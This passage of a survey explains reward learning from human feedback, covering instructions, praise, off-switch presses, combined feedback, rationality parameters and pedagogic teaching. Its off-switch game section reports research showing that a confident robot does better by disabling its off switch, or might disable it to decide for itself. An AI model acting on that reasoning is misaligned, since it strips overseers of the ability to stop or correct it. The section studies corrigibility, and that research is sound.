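An instruction stands for all the trajectories that fit it. A robot that takes "do not go into the water" literally could comply by not moving at all. Jeon and colleagues pointed out that a person who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said so. Their formula accounts for this because the robot also considers the instructions the person could have given but didn't. The formula is equivalent to a standard model of pragmatics.

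Suppose a robot can cross the rug to the door, go round the rug to the door, or stay where it is. Alice can say "go to the door", "avoid the rug" or "stay where you are". The first two instructions each fit two trajectories, and the third fits one. The robot considers two reward functions equally likely. One gives 2 for going round the rug to the door, the other gives 2 for staying put, and each gives 0 for everything else. Alice says "avoid the rug". The two trajectories that fit this instruction are worth 1 on average under either reward function.

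With β = 1, if Alice wants the robot at the door, she says this with probability 0.42. If she wants it to stay, she says this with probability 0.24, because she has a better way to say what she wants. The robot's belief that she wants it at the door therefore rises from 50 to 63 percent.

If the designers left "stay where you are" off the list, the probabilities would be 0.50 and 0.73, and the same words would lower the robot's belief to 41 percent. The person, the instruction and β are the same in both cases, so the change comes only from the designers' guess about what else she might have said.

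The formula also assumes that the robot already knows which trajectories fit which words. Researchers call working this out the language grounding problem. Jeon and colleagues named it as a key difficulty in learning from language, and they took the term "grounding" from it.

### Praise and punishment

The simplest way to use praise and punishment is to treat them as rewards of +1 and −1 and train the robot to collect as much reward as possible. This assumes that people judge an action the same way each time. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people's feedback depends on what the learner currently does. A trainer may praise a small improvement warmly and stop praising it once it becomes routine, as the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes. A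 robot that treated praise as reward would conclude that the action had got worse.

Jeon and colleagues therefore instead interpreted praise as choosing what the robot did, and punishment as choosing what the person had expected it to do. Suppose the robot's behaviour is worth 2 to Alice and β is 1. If she expected something worth 1, she praises the robot with probability 0.73. As her expectation rises to 2 and then 3, the probability that she praises the same behaviour falls to 0.5 and then 0.27.

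The robot usually can't observe what Alice expected, so its designers must supply that too. The set of options also lacks silence, which is how a trainer often responds to behaviour she has come to expect. MacGlashan and colleagues dealt with the same problem differently, with an algorithm called COACH that interprets feedback as a measure of how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot several tasks. This reading is easier to apply because a program can estimate usual behaviour itself, but it doesn't account for people who expect more than the robot has ever done.

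### Switching the robot off

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug. Continuing is worth +1 to Alice if the rug doesn't matter and −2 if it does. Stopping is worth 0 either way. With β = 1, she presses the off switch with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88 if the rug matters and 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27 if it doesn't. If the robot initially thinks the two cases are equally likely, seeing her press the switch raises its belief that the rug matters to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77.

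Doing nothing is also a choice. If Alice watches the robot cross and leaves the switch alone, the robot's belief that the rug matters falls to 0.14. The robot should make this update only if she was watching, since someone in another room never made the choice.

The grounding can also go wrong. Jeon and colleagues took a press to mean that the robot stays where it is for the rest of the task. Suppose Alice presses the switch when the robot is already on the rug, with ten steps left. If she cares about the rug, each step the robot spends on it has a reward of −1. Standing still would total −10, while crossing would take two more steps and earn 1 for reaching the goal, for a total of −1. Under the formula, an Alice who cares about the rug would almost never press the switch, so the robot takes her press as strong evidence that she doesn't care. In reality, she would press it and then lift the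 robot off. The designers can fix this by changing what a press stands for, but only if they notice the problem.

### The off-switch game

A robot learns from the off switch only if it lets Alice press it. Many goals give a robot a reason to stop her, since it can't complete a task once it's switched off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a robot would leave the switch alone in *The Off-Switch Game*. As in the model of oversight in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, the robot can act, switch itself off, or let the human decide. Acting is worth U to the human, an amount the robot doesn't know, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims only to maximize value for the human.

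Suppose the robot's action has a utility U of either +2 or −3, with equal chance. Acting is worth −0.5 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a rational human, she allows the action when U is +2 and stops it when U is −3, so deferring is worth half of 2, or +1, on average. Deferring is therefore the robot's best option here, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human.

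The robot gains from deferring because Alice's decision depends on U. If lightning instead disabled the robot half the time, regardless of U, waiting for it would be worth −0.25, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Deferring to a human who chooses at random would be no better than waiting for the lightning.

Most people fall somewhere between these extremes. With a Boltzmann-rational human at β = 1, deferring is worth 0.81 in the example, still more than the alternatives. But if the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is worth +2, acting straight away is worth 1.75 and deferring is worth 1.67, because the human would wrongly stop a good action about 12 percent of the time. The robot then does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

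When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

Δ = σ² · S − |μ| · P(correction)

S is the average rate at which the chance that she allows the action rises with U, so it measures how well her decisions track what is good for her. P(correction) is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain or her judgement is better, and less reason when it has a strong opinion about the action (a large |μ|).

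Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. The model also leaves out other ways of learning about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself. A later study, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extended the results to any belief and any pattern of human error, and called the bell curve and the Boltzmann model typically unrealistic.

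### How far the unity goes

Jeon and colleagues acknowledged that some kinds of feedback fit the formula only after slight changes to the original methods, and that it won't apply to every kind. When the feedback is the state of the world, the change affects what the robot concludes. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the observed state. Jeon and colleagues' formula instead treats the person as choosing the final state, and the robot scores each possible state by the average reward of the pasts that end there. They described the result as almost the same as the original.

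The difference matters when something happens without the person's involvement. Suppose dust covers Alice's vase nine times out of ten, whatever she does. The robot considers two equally likely rewards, one under which a dusty vase is worth 1 point and one under which she doesn't care. It finds the vase dusty. With RLSP, the probability of dust is 0.9 under both rewards, so the robot correctly learns nothing about which one is right. In the choice version with β = 1, Alice "chooses" the dusty state with probability 0.73 if she likes dust and 0.5 if she doesn't care, so the robot's belief that she likes dust rises from 50 to 59 percent. The choice version assumes she chose the dust, while RLSP accounts for how the world works when it computes how likely each past was.

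The formula also includes only the value of the outcome to the person, not the effort of giving the feedback. Alice may tolerate a slightly crooked path because the arm is heavy, and a robot that ignores this will conclude that she likes the path. Jeon and colleagues said effort would be easy to add, and Bajcsy and colleagues' model already included it. The formula also has a single reward, but the designer who writes the proxy reward and the customer who presses the switch may want conflicting things. Jeon and colleagues thought that adapting to the user might be desirable in a household robot, but that the makers of a self-driving car might need to set some limits in advance.

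Reviewers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS at first questioned whether the paper by Jeon and colleagues was more than a literature review with an interesting framework, but after discussion they agreed that it made existing methods easier to compare. The formula also lets a robot combine a demonstration with a later push, or work out which kind of feedback would be most informative to ask for, because it gives every signal a probability under every candidate reward.

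The framework also shows how to interpret new kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues gave the hypothetical example of asking a person to mark the best part of a trajectory. The options are all the segments of a given length, and each segment stands for itself. One can then use the formula to infer the reward from the person's choice.

The recipe leaves most of the difficult decisions to the modeller, who has to choose the options, the grounding, β and the candidate rewards. With enough freedom in these decisions, a modeller can describe almost any behaviour as a choice that serves some reward, so a signal's fit to the formula is weak evidence that people behave that way. Each description has to be checked against how people give that kind of feedback, as MacGlashan and colleagues did for praise. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot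 Interaction* (2022) raised the practical objection that a robot learning in this way from several kinds of feedback needs prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind, which is hard to provide when the robot is supposed to learn new ones.

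## What has been gained by combining several kinds of feedback?

Combining several kinds of feedback has helped robots in simulation, mainly because one kind can resolve ambiguity left by another. The gain depends on knowing how reliable a person is with each kind, and there is little evidence from real people.

Jeon and colleagues combined signals by multiplying their probabilities. If Alice gives signals c₁ to c_n, then

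P(c₁, …, c_n | r) = P(c₁ | r, C₁) · … · P(c_n | r, C_n)

Each factor is the choice formula with its own options, grounding and β. Suppose a robot considers two rewards equally likely. Alice's demonstration is three times as probable under the first reward as under the second, and her answer to a later comparison is twice as probable under the first. The odds become six to one in favor of the first reward, so the robot's belief in it rises from 50 to 86 percent.

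The rule assumes that the signals are independent given the reward, so once the robot knows what Alice wants, her demonstration doesn't help it predict how she will answer the comparison. This assumption fails when the same mistake affects both signals. If Alice wrongly thinks a vase is plastic, she may steer the robot through it and also prefer such a route in a comparison, and the robot will count one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

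### Three signals for a robot arm

Jeon and colleagues illustrated the rule with a robot arm that had to trade off efficiency against its distance from a table and from a person. They considered 1,371 possible weightings of these three features and used the version of the formula in which each signal rules out every reward that contradicts it.

The designer began with a proxy reward that weighted the features equally and produced the right motion in two training environments. Many other weightings were also consistent with this evidence, and some of them moved the arm too close to the person in two test environments. The robot then proposed an inefficient path that stayed close to the table, and the person replaced it with a more direct one. Finally, the person chose the more efficient of two paths in a comparison. Every weighting consistent with all three kinds of feedback produced the right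 motion in all four environments.

The answers in this case study followed a known true reward without error. Jeon and colleagues also did not try three signals of the same kind, so although the study shows that different signals can complement one another, it does not show that variety is better than quantity.

### Which kind to ask for next

A robot can calculate the expected information gain from a demonstration and from a comparison, then request the one with the higher gain. The flight-booking program in active inverse reward design chose its questions the same way, but they were all about rewards.

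Jeon and colleagues tested a simplified version on eight grids of 25 by 25 squares, four for asking questions and four for measuring regret. The reward depended on the red, green and blue values of the squares. At each of ten steps, the robot asked the question it expected to leave the fewest candidate rewards. On average over 50 true rewards, demonstrations ruled out the most candidates early on but soon added little. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually narrowed the candidates further. A robot that could use both incurred lower regret than one limited to demonstrations, and it needed fewer questions than one limited to comparisons.

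A demonstration contains many choices. If Alice takes ten steps with five possible actions at each, she has turned down 40 alternatives. But all of these choices concern the best route, and a few demonstrations may reveal most of what best routes can show about her preferences. A comparison can show which of two routes she prefers even if she would never take either.

Jeon and colleagues took the result as support for earlier practice. They wrote that others had already chosen by hand to train a reward model on demonstrations first and then refine it with comparisons, including Ibarz and others for Atari video games in 2018 and Palan and others for motion planning in 2019. Developers of language models also adopted a similar order. But the experiment assumed that the person never made a mistake, and the best order depends on whether that is true.

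### A β for each kind of feedback

People are more reliable with some kinds of feedback than others. Steering a robot, for example, is often harder than choosing between two finished routes. But researchers usually set β to 1 or another fixed value for every kind. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much this harms reward learning.

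When a robot combines signals, β determines how much weight each one gets. Suppose the robot considers two rewards equally likely, and Alice's answer to a comparison favours the first by one unit. She then slips while steering, and her demonstration favours the second by one unit. If the robot uses the same β for both signals, they cancel out and its belief in each reward stays at 50 percent. If it uses a β of 3 for the comparison and 0.3 for the demonstration, its belief in the first reward rises to 94 percent.

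To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues gave the person four known rewards and asked for five answers that served each one. Suppose one option is better by one unit in all 20 cases, and Alice chooses it 15 times. The β that best fits her answers is ln(15/5), or about 1.1. If she chooses it only 11 times, β is about 0.2.

They then compared the fitted values with a default of 1 on 10-by-10 grids, where the reward depended on the colour of the squares. With a simulated Boltzmann-rational person, fitting β gave much lower regret than the default when the feedback was poor, and did about as well as using the true β. Fitting also helped when the simulated person was short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, neither of which the Boltzmann model describes. With both biases at once, the average regret was 0.37 for the default, 0.11 for the fitted β and 0.05 for a robot given the exact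 biases. Fitting did not help when the person was overly optimistic about what would happen.

Setting β too high does more damage than setting it too low. Suppose Alice mistakenly chooses an option that is worse by one unit, and the only other candidate reward favours that option by the same amount. If the robot starts at even odds, its belief in her real reward falls to 27 percent at β = 1 and to 0.7 percent at β = 5. If she never makes mistakes, a low β only makes the robot slower to become confident. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommended erring on the low side when β can't be estimated well.

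That advice applies to interpreting answers, but a wrong β can also lead the robot to ask the wrong questions. In one simulation the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, while the default was 1 for all three. Using the true values to choose questions helped more than using them to interpret answers, because the robot then asked for comparisons, and interpreting those with too low a β did little harm. The β used to interpret answers mattered more when the default was far too high for every kind of feedback and demonstrations were the most reliable.

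### Demonstrations do not always come first

Ghosal and colleagues also found that the most informative kind of feedback depends on β, the person's reliability, even when β is the same for every kind. Demonstrations were most informative when the person was reliable, and comparisons when the person was erratic. A demonstration by someone who acts almost at random usually reveals little about the reward, while a comparison can limit her to two options whose difference matters.

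Seven people took part in a small test of these ideas. Each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons, divided among five assigned rewards. To make demonstrating difficult, the researchers had the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person did not press a key. Fitting β reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and it helped far more when the robot chose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The participants already knew the reward they were meant to convey, so the test did not show how to estimate β for someone whose wishes are unknown. Ghosal and colleagues suggested averaging over the possible rewards in that case, but they did not try it in the main experiments.

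In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) again assumed a person who never errs and measured the share of possible rewards that remained after each kind of feedback. With five pieces of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest share and emergency stops the largest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest share, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops, which agrees with the order that Jeon and colleagues found. Comparisons overtake demonstrations because they can eventually rank every route against every other.

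Larian and colleagues also proved that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward uncertain. Their algorithm therefore first chooses environments that reveal different things about the reward, then chooses the feedback to give in each. For the same amount of feedback, it led to much lower regret in new environments than spreading the feedback evenly, so varying the environments can help as much as varying the kinds of feedback.

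### The choice of channel as evidence

If Alice can either push the robot or switch it off, her decision to push is also informative. Jeon and colleagues called this decision a meta-choice. It breaks the independence assumption, because the meaning of a signal now depends on what other kinds of signal she could have used. They modelled it with a second Boltzmann choice:

P(kind i | r) = exp(β₀ · Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β₀ · Rⱼ)

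Here Rᵢ is the average reward of the trajectories that would result if she used feedback of kind i, and β₀ measures how well she chooses between kinds. The robot multiplies this probability by the probability of the particular signal she then gave.

Suppose the robot is heading for a goal through lava, and Alice pushes it onto a path around the lava. It is considering two rewards that both penalise lava, but one values the goal at 2 and the other at 0. Every path she could push it onto ends at the goal, so the push alone does not distinguish between them. Suppose she could also have switched the robot off, which is worth 0 under both rewards. With β₀ = 1, she pushes with probability 0.88 if the goal is worth 2 and 0.50 if it is worth 0. Her push therefore raises the robot's belief that she cares about the goal from 50 to 64 percent.

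Jeon and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a simulated person in two layouts. In one, every correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was better, while in the other a correction was better. In both layouts, a robot that considered the option the person had not used learned more from the same signal. It also had lower regret in new environments, and this advantage grew with β₀.

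The inference goes wrong if Alice didn't compare the options. If she pushed the robot only because it was next to her and the switch was across the room, the robot should have stayed at 50 percent. Jeon and colleagues simulated people who chose between kinds of feedback at random, and found that robots that assumed the choices weren't random reached badly distorted beliefs and had high regret. When people chose at least moderately well, the exact value of β₀ mattered much less. They concluded that it is safer to ignore meta-choice for people who are poor at it.

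### Six kinds under one protocol

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison outside Berkeley in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten standard reinforcement-learning environments, including walking robots and highway driving. The feedback consisted of ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that give a typical situation a score, and comparisons between two such situations. For each kind, they collected 10,000 examples, trained a neural network to predict reward from them, and trained an agent on the network's predictions.

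The two kinds of feedback based on descriptions generally worked best, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Descriptions also worked well when the researchers added noise. However, the simulation gave each situation the average of its true rewards, and a person would find it much harder to score thousands of typical situations accurately. Metz and colleagues acknowledged that descriptions are hard to collect in practice.

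They then combined the six networks by averaging their predictions, with and without giving more weight to the more confident networks. For a two-legged runner, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average of the single kinds. The combination used six times as many examples as any one network, so extra data alone did not guarantee an improvement. In preliminary tests on the runner, pairs that left out corrections, the weakest kind, beat either of their two kinds alone, while a combination of four kinds that included corrections did relatively poorly.

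Averaging separate networks differs from the product rule because each network learns its own reward before they are combined. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) criticised averaging because the networks' rewards may be on different scales. Their method trains one network on demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together. For each situation and action, the network outputs an average reward and an uncertainty. Training adds the logarithms of the probabilities of all the signals, which is the product rule in another form. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how much each kind of feedback should count. A second network estimates the long-run value of actions, which the models of demonstrations and stops require. Baur and colleagues reported that the method did better than learning from any one kind of feedback, and that its agents coped better with changes to their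 environment.

### How much depends on the common formula

Baur and colleagues treated the reward-rational formula as one of several ways to relate a signal to a reward. For ratings, they used a statistical model in which the person divides a quality scale at a few cut-off points. For stops, they assumed that the person becomes more likely to intervene at each moment as the robot loses more reward by acting badly.

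When Alice switches off a robot on her rug, the choice formula wrongly implies that she doesn't care about the rug. This model of stops, used by Baur and colleagues, avoids that mistake. In the model, a robot that crosses a rug she cares about keeps losing reward, so she becomes more likely to stop it. If she doesn't mind, a robot that crosses by the best route loses nothing, and she never stops it. The model's weakness is that an accidental stop would therefore convince the robot that something was wrong.

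Combining several kinds of feedback requires a single shared reward and a reasonable model of how each kind arises, but the models need not have the same form. The gain does not come only from having more data. Jeon and colleagues allowed the same number of questions in each condition, and the robot that could use both kinds of feedback still did better than the one limited to demonstrations.

The common formula is most useful when a robot must choose between kinds of feedback, because it puts their expected information on the same scale. People can set a sensible order by hand, as Ibarz and colleagues did, but a fixed order cannot adjust to someone who demonstrates badly. The number of questions doesn't reflect a person's effort, since a demonstration can take much longer than a comparison. Jeon and colleagues noted that a robot could account for this effort when choosing a question, and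 Ghosal and colleagues left that to future work.

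## Should a robot assume that it is being taught?

On the evidence so far, a robot should not assume by default that it is being taught. Most of the methods described above assume that a person demonstrating a task is doing it as well as she can. But if Alice knows that a robot is learning from her, she may act in a way that makes her wishes clearer, and a robot that expects this can learn more from what she does. However, if she is not teaching, the same robot may draw far too strong a conclusion from her actions.

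In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) distinguished two kinds of human and two kinds of robot. A literal human does the task without trying to teach, and a literal robot assumes it is watching a literal human. A pedagogic human chooses actions that would teach a literal robot what she wants, and a pedagogic robot assumes it is watching a pedagogic human.

In one example, a robot knows it may use the pavement and has to learn from watching Alice whether it may also walk on the grass. If Alice is literal, she walks on the grass half the time when she doesn't mind it, because both routes suit her equally well, and always takes the pavement when she does mind. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees her on the pavement. A literal robot puts the probability that grass is fine at 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third.

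If Alice is teaching and doesn't mind the grass, she always walks on it, because that is the only way to show that it is fine. A robot that assumes she is teaching therefore concludes that grass is off limits when it sees her on the pavement. If she doesn't mind the grass but isn't teaching, the robot reaches this wrong conclusion half the time, and with complete certainty.

### A game in which teaching pays

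The idea that people will teach comes from the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game of 2016, a Markov decision process (MDP) with two players, a human and a robot. The transition probabilities depend on both players' actions. The players share a reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), but only the human sees its parameters θ. The game begins with a random draw of θ and the first state, and at each step both players see the state and choose their actions. The rules include nothing about teaching, but the human can gain by giving up some reward early on to teach the robot.

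Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an example about office supplies to show that a person can do better by teaching a robot than by maximizing her immediate reward. A paperclip is worth θ to Alice and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Alice makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. When θ is 0.49, Alice's best choice for her own turn is two staples, worth 1.02. The robot then learns only that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

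Although the robot in this example expects Alice simply to do the task, she does better by teaching it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore advised designers to expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour. They also simulated a robot that watched a demonstrator steer it around a grid and then had to act alone from a random position. A demonstrator who was only doing the task went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, while one who was teaching visited both valuable areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot had lower regret when it learned from teaching.

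Finding the best pair of strategies is hard because each player's best action depends on what the other will make of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the problem to one with a single decision-maker, a coordinator who does not know θ. The coordinator gives the robot an action and gives Alice a rule for what to do under each possible θ. This works because θ is the only thing Alice knows that the robot doesn't, so the robot's current belief about θ sums up everything it needs from the past. But the solution assumes that the players agreed on their strategies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality".

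### Robots that expect a teacher

People and robots usually have no such agreement, and people make mistakes. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfect human with a Boltzmann-rational one. In their version Alice sees the robot's action before choosing her own, and she picks action a_H with probability proportional to

exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

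where b is the robot's current belief about θ and Q is the total reward the team can expect from then on. Q includes what the robot will do after it has learned from her action, so Alice tends to choose informative actions without having teaching as a separate goal. The robot uses the same formula to update its belief by Bayes' rule. This makes the definition circular, because Q depends on how the robot interprets her action, and the interpretation depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues looked for values at which the two agree, working backwards from the last step of the task.

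They tested the method on a simulated cooking task in which the robot did not know the recipe. In one case Alice wanted soup but the robot expected salad. She waited instead of adding spinach, and the robot inferred that she wanted soup, because a teacher who wanted salad would have added the spinach. With four possible recipes and a β of 5, Alice and the robot made the right dish 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when Alice ignored the robot's need to learn and the robot used standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). With a β of 1, the figures were 29 and 24 percent. The simulated Alice behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted, so these figures are a best case.

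Even then, Alice and the robot can settle on more than one convention. If Alice has a red and a blue button, the robot could take the red one to mean "fetch the red object" or "fetch the blue object", and either works if both use it. People tend to settle on the obvious one. Fisac and colleagues thought robots would need to do the same, but their method doesn't include a way to do it.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the game much faster to solve. The earlier method searched through every rule Alice might follow. With six recipes and three possible actions (adding either of two ingredients or waiting), there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules. But Alice knows θ, so the new method can compute her response directly for any given robot plan. With three recipes, this cut the time from 395 seconds to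 0.11. With four, the earlier method ran out of memory.

Malik and colleagues also simulated cases where the human didn't behave as the robot expected. Averaged over the robot's expectations, humans who taught got the right recipe more than 90 percent of the time, even if they made random errors. Humans who simply did the task succeeded about 70 percent of the time if they were rational and 41 percent if they made errors. The robot's expectations mattered much less, so most of the gain came from the human's teaching.

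### How people teach

People change their behaviour when they teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models a teacher who picks a demonstration according to how strongly it would lead an observer who assumes nobody is teaching to the right reward. The paper compares this to teaching the idea of even numbers. The examples 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are equally likely to come up at random, but a learner who saw only 2, 2, 2 would probably think the concept was "the number 2".

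They then recruited 60 people to move a marker across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or take away 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants just did the task, and others knew that another person would learn from their moves. Those who were teaching crossed more of the safe colours and often looped back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, yet the two groups earned about the same number of points. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching, learned the rewards better from the teachers.

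Expecting to be taught also helps people, but less than watching someone who is teaching. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018), new participants watched these recordings and judged which colours were safe. Watching a teacher raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of about 1.5, while being told that the person was teaching them raised the odds by a factor of about 1.14. There was no sign that the effect of being told this depended on whether it was true.

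The evidence from people working with robots is thinner. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one that expected to be taught and one that didn't. The robot that expected teaching was clearly more successful only when there were five possible recipes, but 10 of the 12 participants preferred it. Malik and colleagues had told participants which robot was which, and 10 participants had technical backgrounds. Even so, many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one had chosen ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". This is some evidence that people teach without being asked to.

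Teaching a robot well is probably harder than these small tasks suggest. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) pointed out that a teacher has to consider both the task and how the robot learns, so an ordinary good demonstration may be easier to give. A robot may also perceive a room differently from a person. In the human teaching game in *Show or Tell?*, this kind of mismatch between teacher and learner harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

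### Which mistake costs more

Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse, reading a teacher literally or reading a literal person as a teacher. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and the pedagogic human, R₀ and R₁ for the literal and the pedagogic robot, and U for the payoff they share. The proof has three steps:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best possible response to a person who teaches.
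2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because teaching a literal robot works at least as well as not teaching it.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best possible response to a person who simply does the task.

The last two steps give U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), so a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The result holds for any task in which the human and the robot share a payoff. It requires only that Alice's teaching does no harm, not that she teaches perfectly. The robots have to meet a much stricter condition. Each must respond optimally to the kind of person it expects, so its model of that person has to be accurate.

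Suppose that, in the grass example, the robot has an errand of its own after watching Alice. Crossing the grass is worth 3 points if grass is fine and −3 if it isn't, and the pavement is worth 0. The robot can also ask Alice first, which costs half a point. After seeing her on the pavement, a literal robot asks, while a pedagogic robot keeps to the pavement. Both cross if they saw her on the grass. The average payoffs are:

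| | Alice simply does the task | Alice teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.5 |

As the proof requires, 1.25 is more than 0.75. But these two figures are for different kinds of people, and a designer can choose the robot but not the person. For that choice, the proof implies only that the literal robot has the better worst case, here 1.125 against 0.75. Which robot does better on average depends on how many people teach, and with these numbers the pedagogic robot does better if more than 60 percent do.

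### A test on recorded demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues collected in 2016. Each robot watched a demonstration and guessed which of the eight rewards the person had in mind. The model of a teacher came from the 2018 study and describes someone who earns points on the grid plus a bonus whenever her move raises a literal robot's belief in the true reward.

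As the proof predicts, the literal robot learning from teachers was significantly more accurate than the pedagogic robot learning from people who were just doing the task. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one when both learned from teachers, but that difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore showed no benefit from assuming that people were teaching, even when they were.

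This contradicts the first step of the proof, so one of its conditions must have failed. When Milli and Dragan replaced the recordings with simulated teachers who followed the model, the pedagogic robot did better, as expected. Real teachers evidently differed from the model. Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group had not taught, or had taught only part of the time. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of the people just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of those asked to teach.

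They simulated a group in which only 70 percent of the people followed the teaching model, and the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also simulated people who mixed the two styles from move to move. When everyone mixed them equally, which was the best single setting for the whole group, the pedagogic robot was 97 percent accurate. When each simulated person had the mixture that best fitted a real participant, its accuracy was again 90 percent.

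This explains only part of the result, because a pedagogic robot with 90 percent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one in the simulations. Milli and Dragan concluded that the real teachers also departed from the model in ways they had not identified, and that the literal robot handled these departures better. The test covers one small task and one model of teaching, so a better model might reverse the result.

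### Better prediction, worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people, but its guesses about the reward did not improve. The mixed model they used predicted the teachers' moves far better than either the literal or the pedagogic model alone.

They used a small example to show that better prediction can even make the guesses worse. Suppose each person wants either A or B and takes one of three routes. The table gives the number of people who took each route and the probabilities that two models assign to the routes.

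| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People who want B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, for A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First model, for B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model, for B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly. The probability it gives to all nine choices is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, four times the second model's (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵.

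Now let a robot use each model to work out what each person wants, starting at even odds. Route 1 always means A and route 3 always means B, so only the three people on route 2 are in doubt. With the first model, the robot stays at one half for each of them, and the probability it gives to all three correct answers is (1/2)³ = 1/8. With the second model, it gives A one third and B two thirds. One of the three people wants A and two want B, so the probability is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148, which is better than 0.125. (The paper prints an exponent of 3 instead of 2. That would make the second model worse and contradict the claim, so it appears to be a slip.)

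The second model scores higher because its error happens to offset an error in the robot's starting odds. Twice as many people in the data want B as want A, but the robot starts at even odds. If it started with B at two thirds, the first model would score 4/27, or about 0.148, and the second 16/125, or 0.128. This can't explain the tile experiment, because every participant demonstrated all eight rewards, so even odds were correct. But a model of behaviour can also predict better by capturing habits unrelated to the reward, which doesn't improve its guesses about the reward. Milli and Dragan noted that designers could instead fit the model directly to infer rewards well, but that this is much harder to compute.

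### Robots that are easier to teach

A robot could also remain uncertain about whether it is being taught. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes an observer who infers both what a person wants and whether she is trying to show it. If the robot in the grass example thinks there is an even chance that Alice is teaching, seeing her on the pavement lowers its belief that grass is fine to one fifth, between the literal robot's one third and the pedagogic robot's zero. It would still ask before crossing. The chance that a person is teaching is hard to estimate. Milli and Dragan's mixed model was a similar compromise, and it didn't help the robot.

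Milli and Dragan suggested working on the human side instead, by building simple robots that people find easy to teach. The 2016 simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hint at how to do this. The simulations varied how close to optimal the robot expected its teacher's behaviour to be. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing. One that expected perfect behaviour was also hard to teach, because many different rewards have the same best route and the teacher could not show which one was correct. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a person who was good at the task but sometimes took a worse route.

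## How much damage do errors in the model of the human do?

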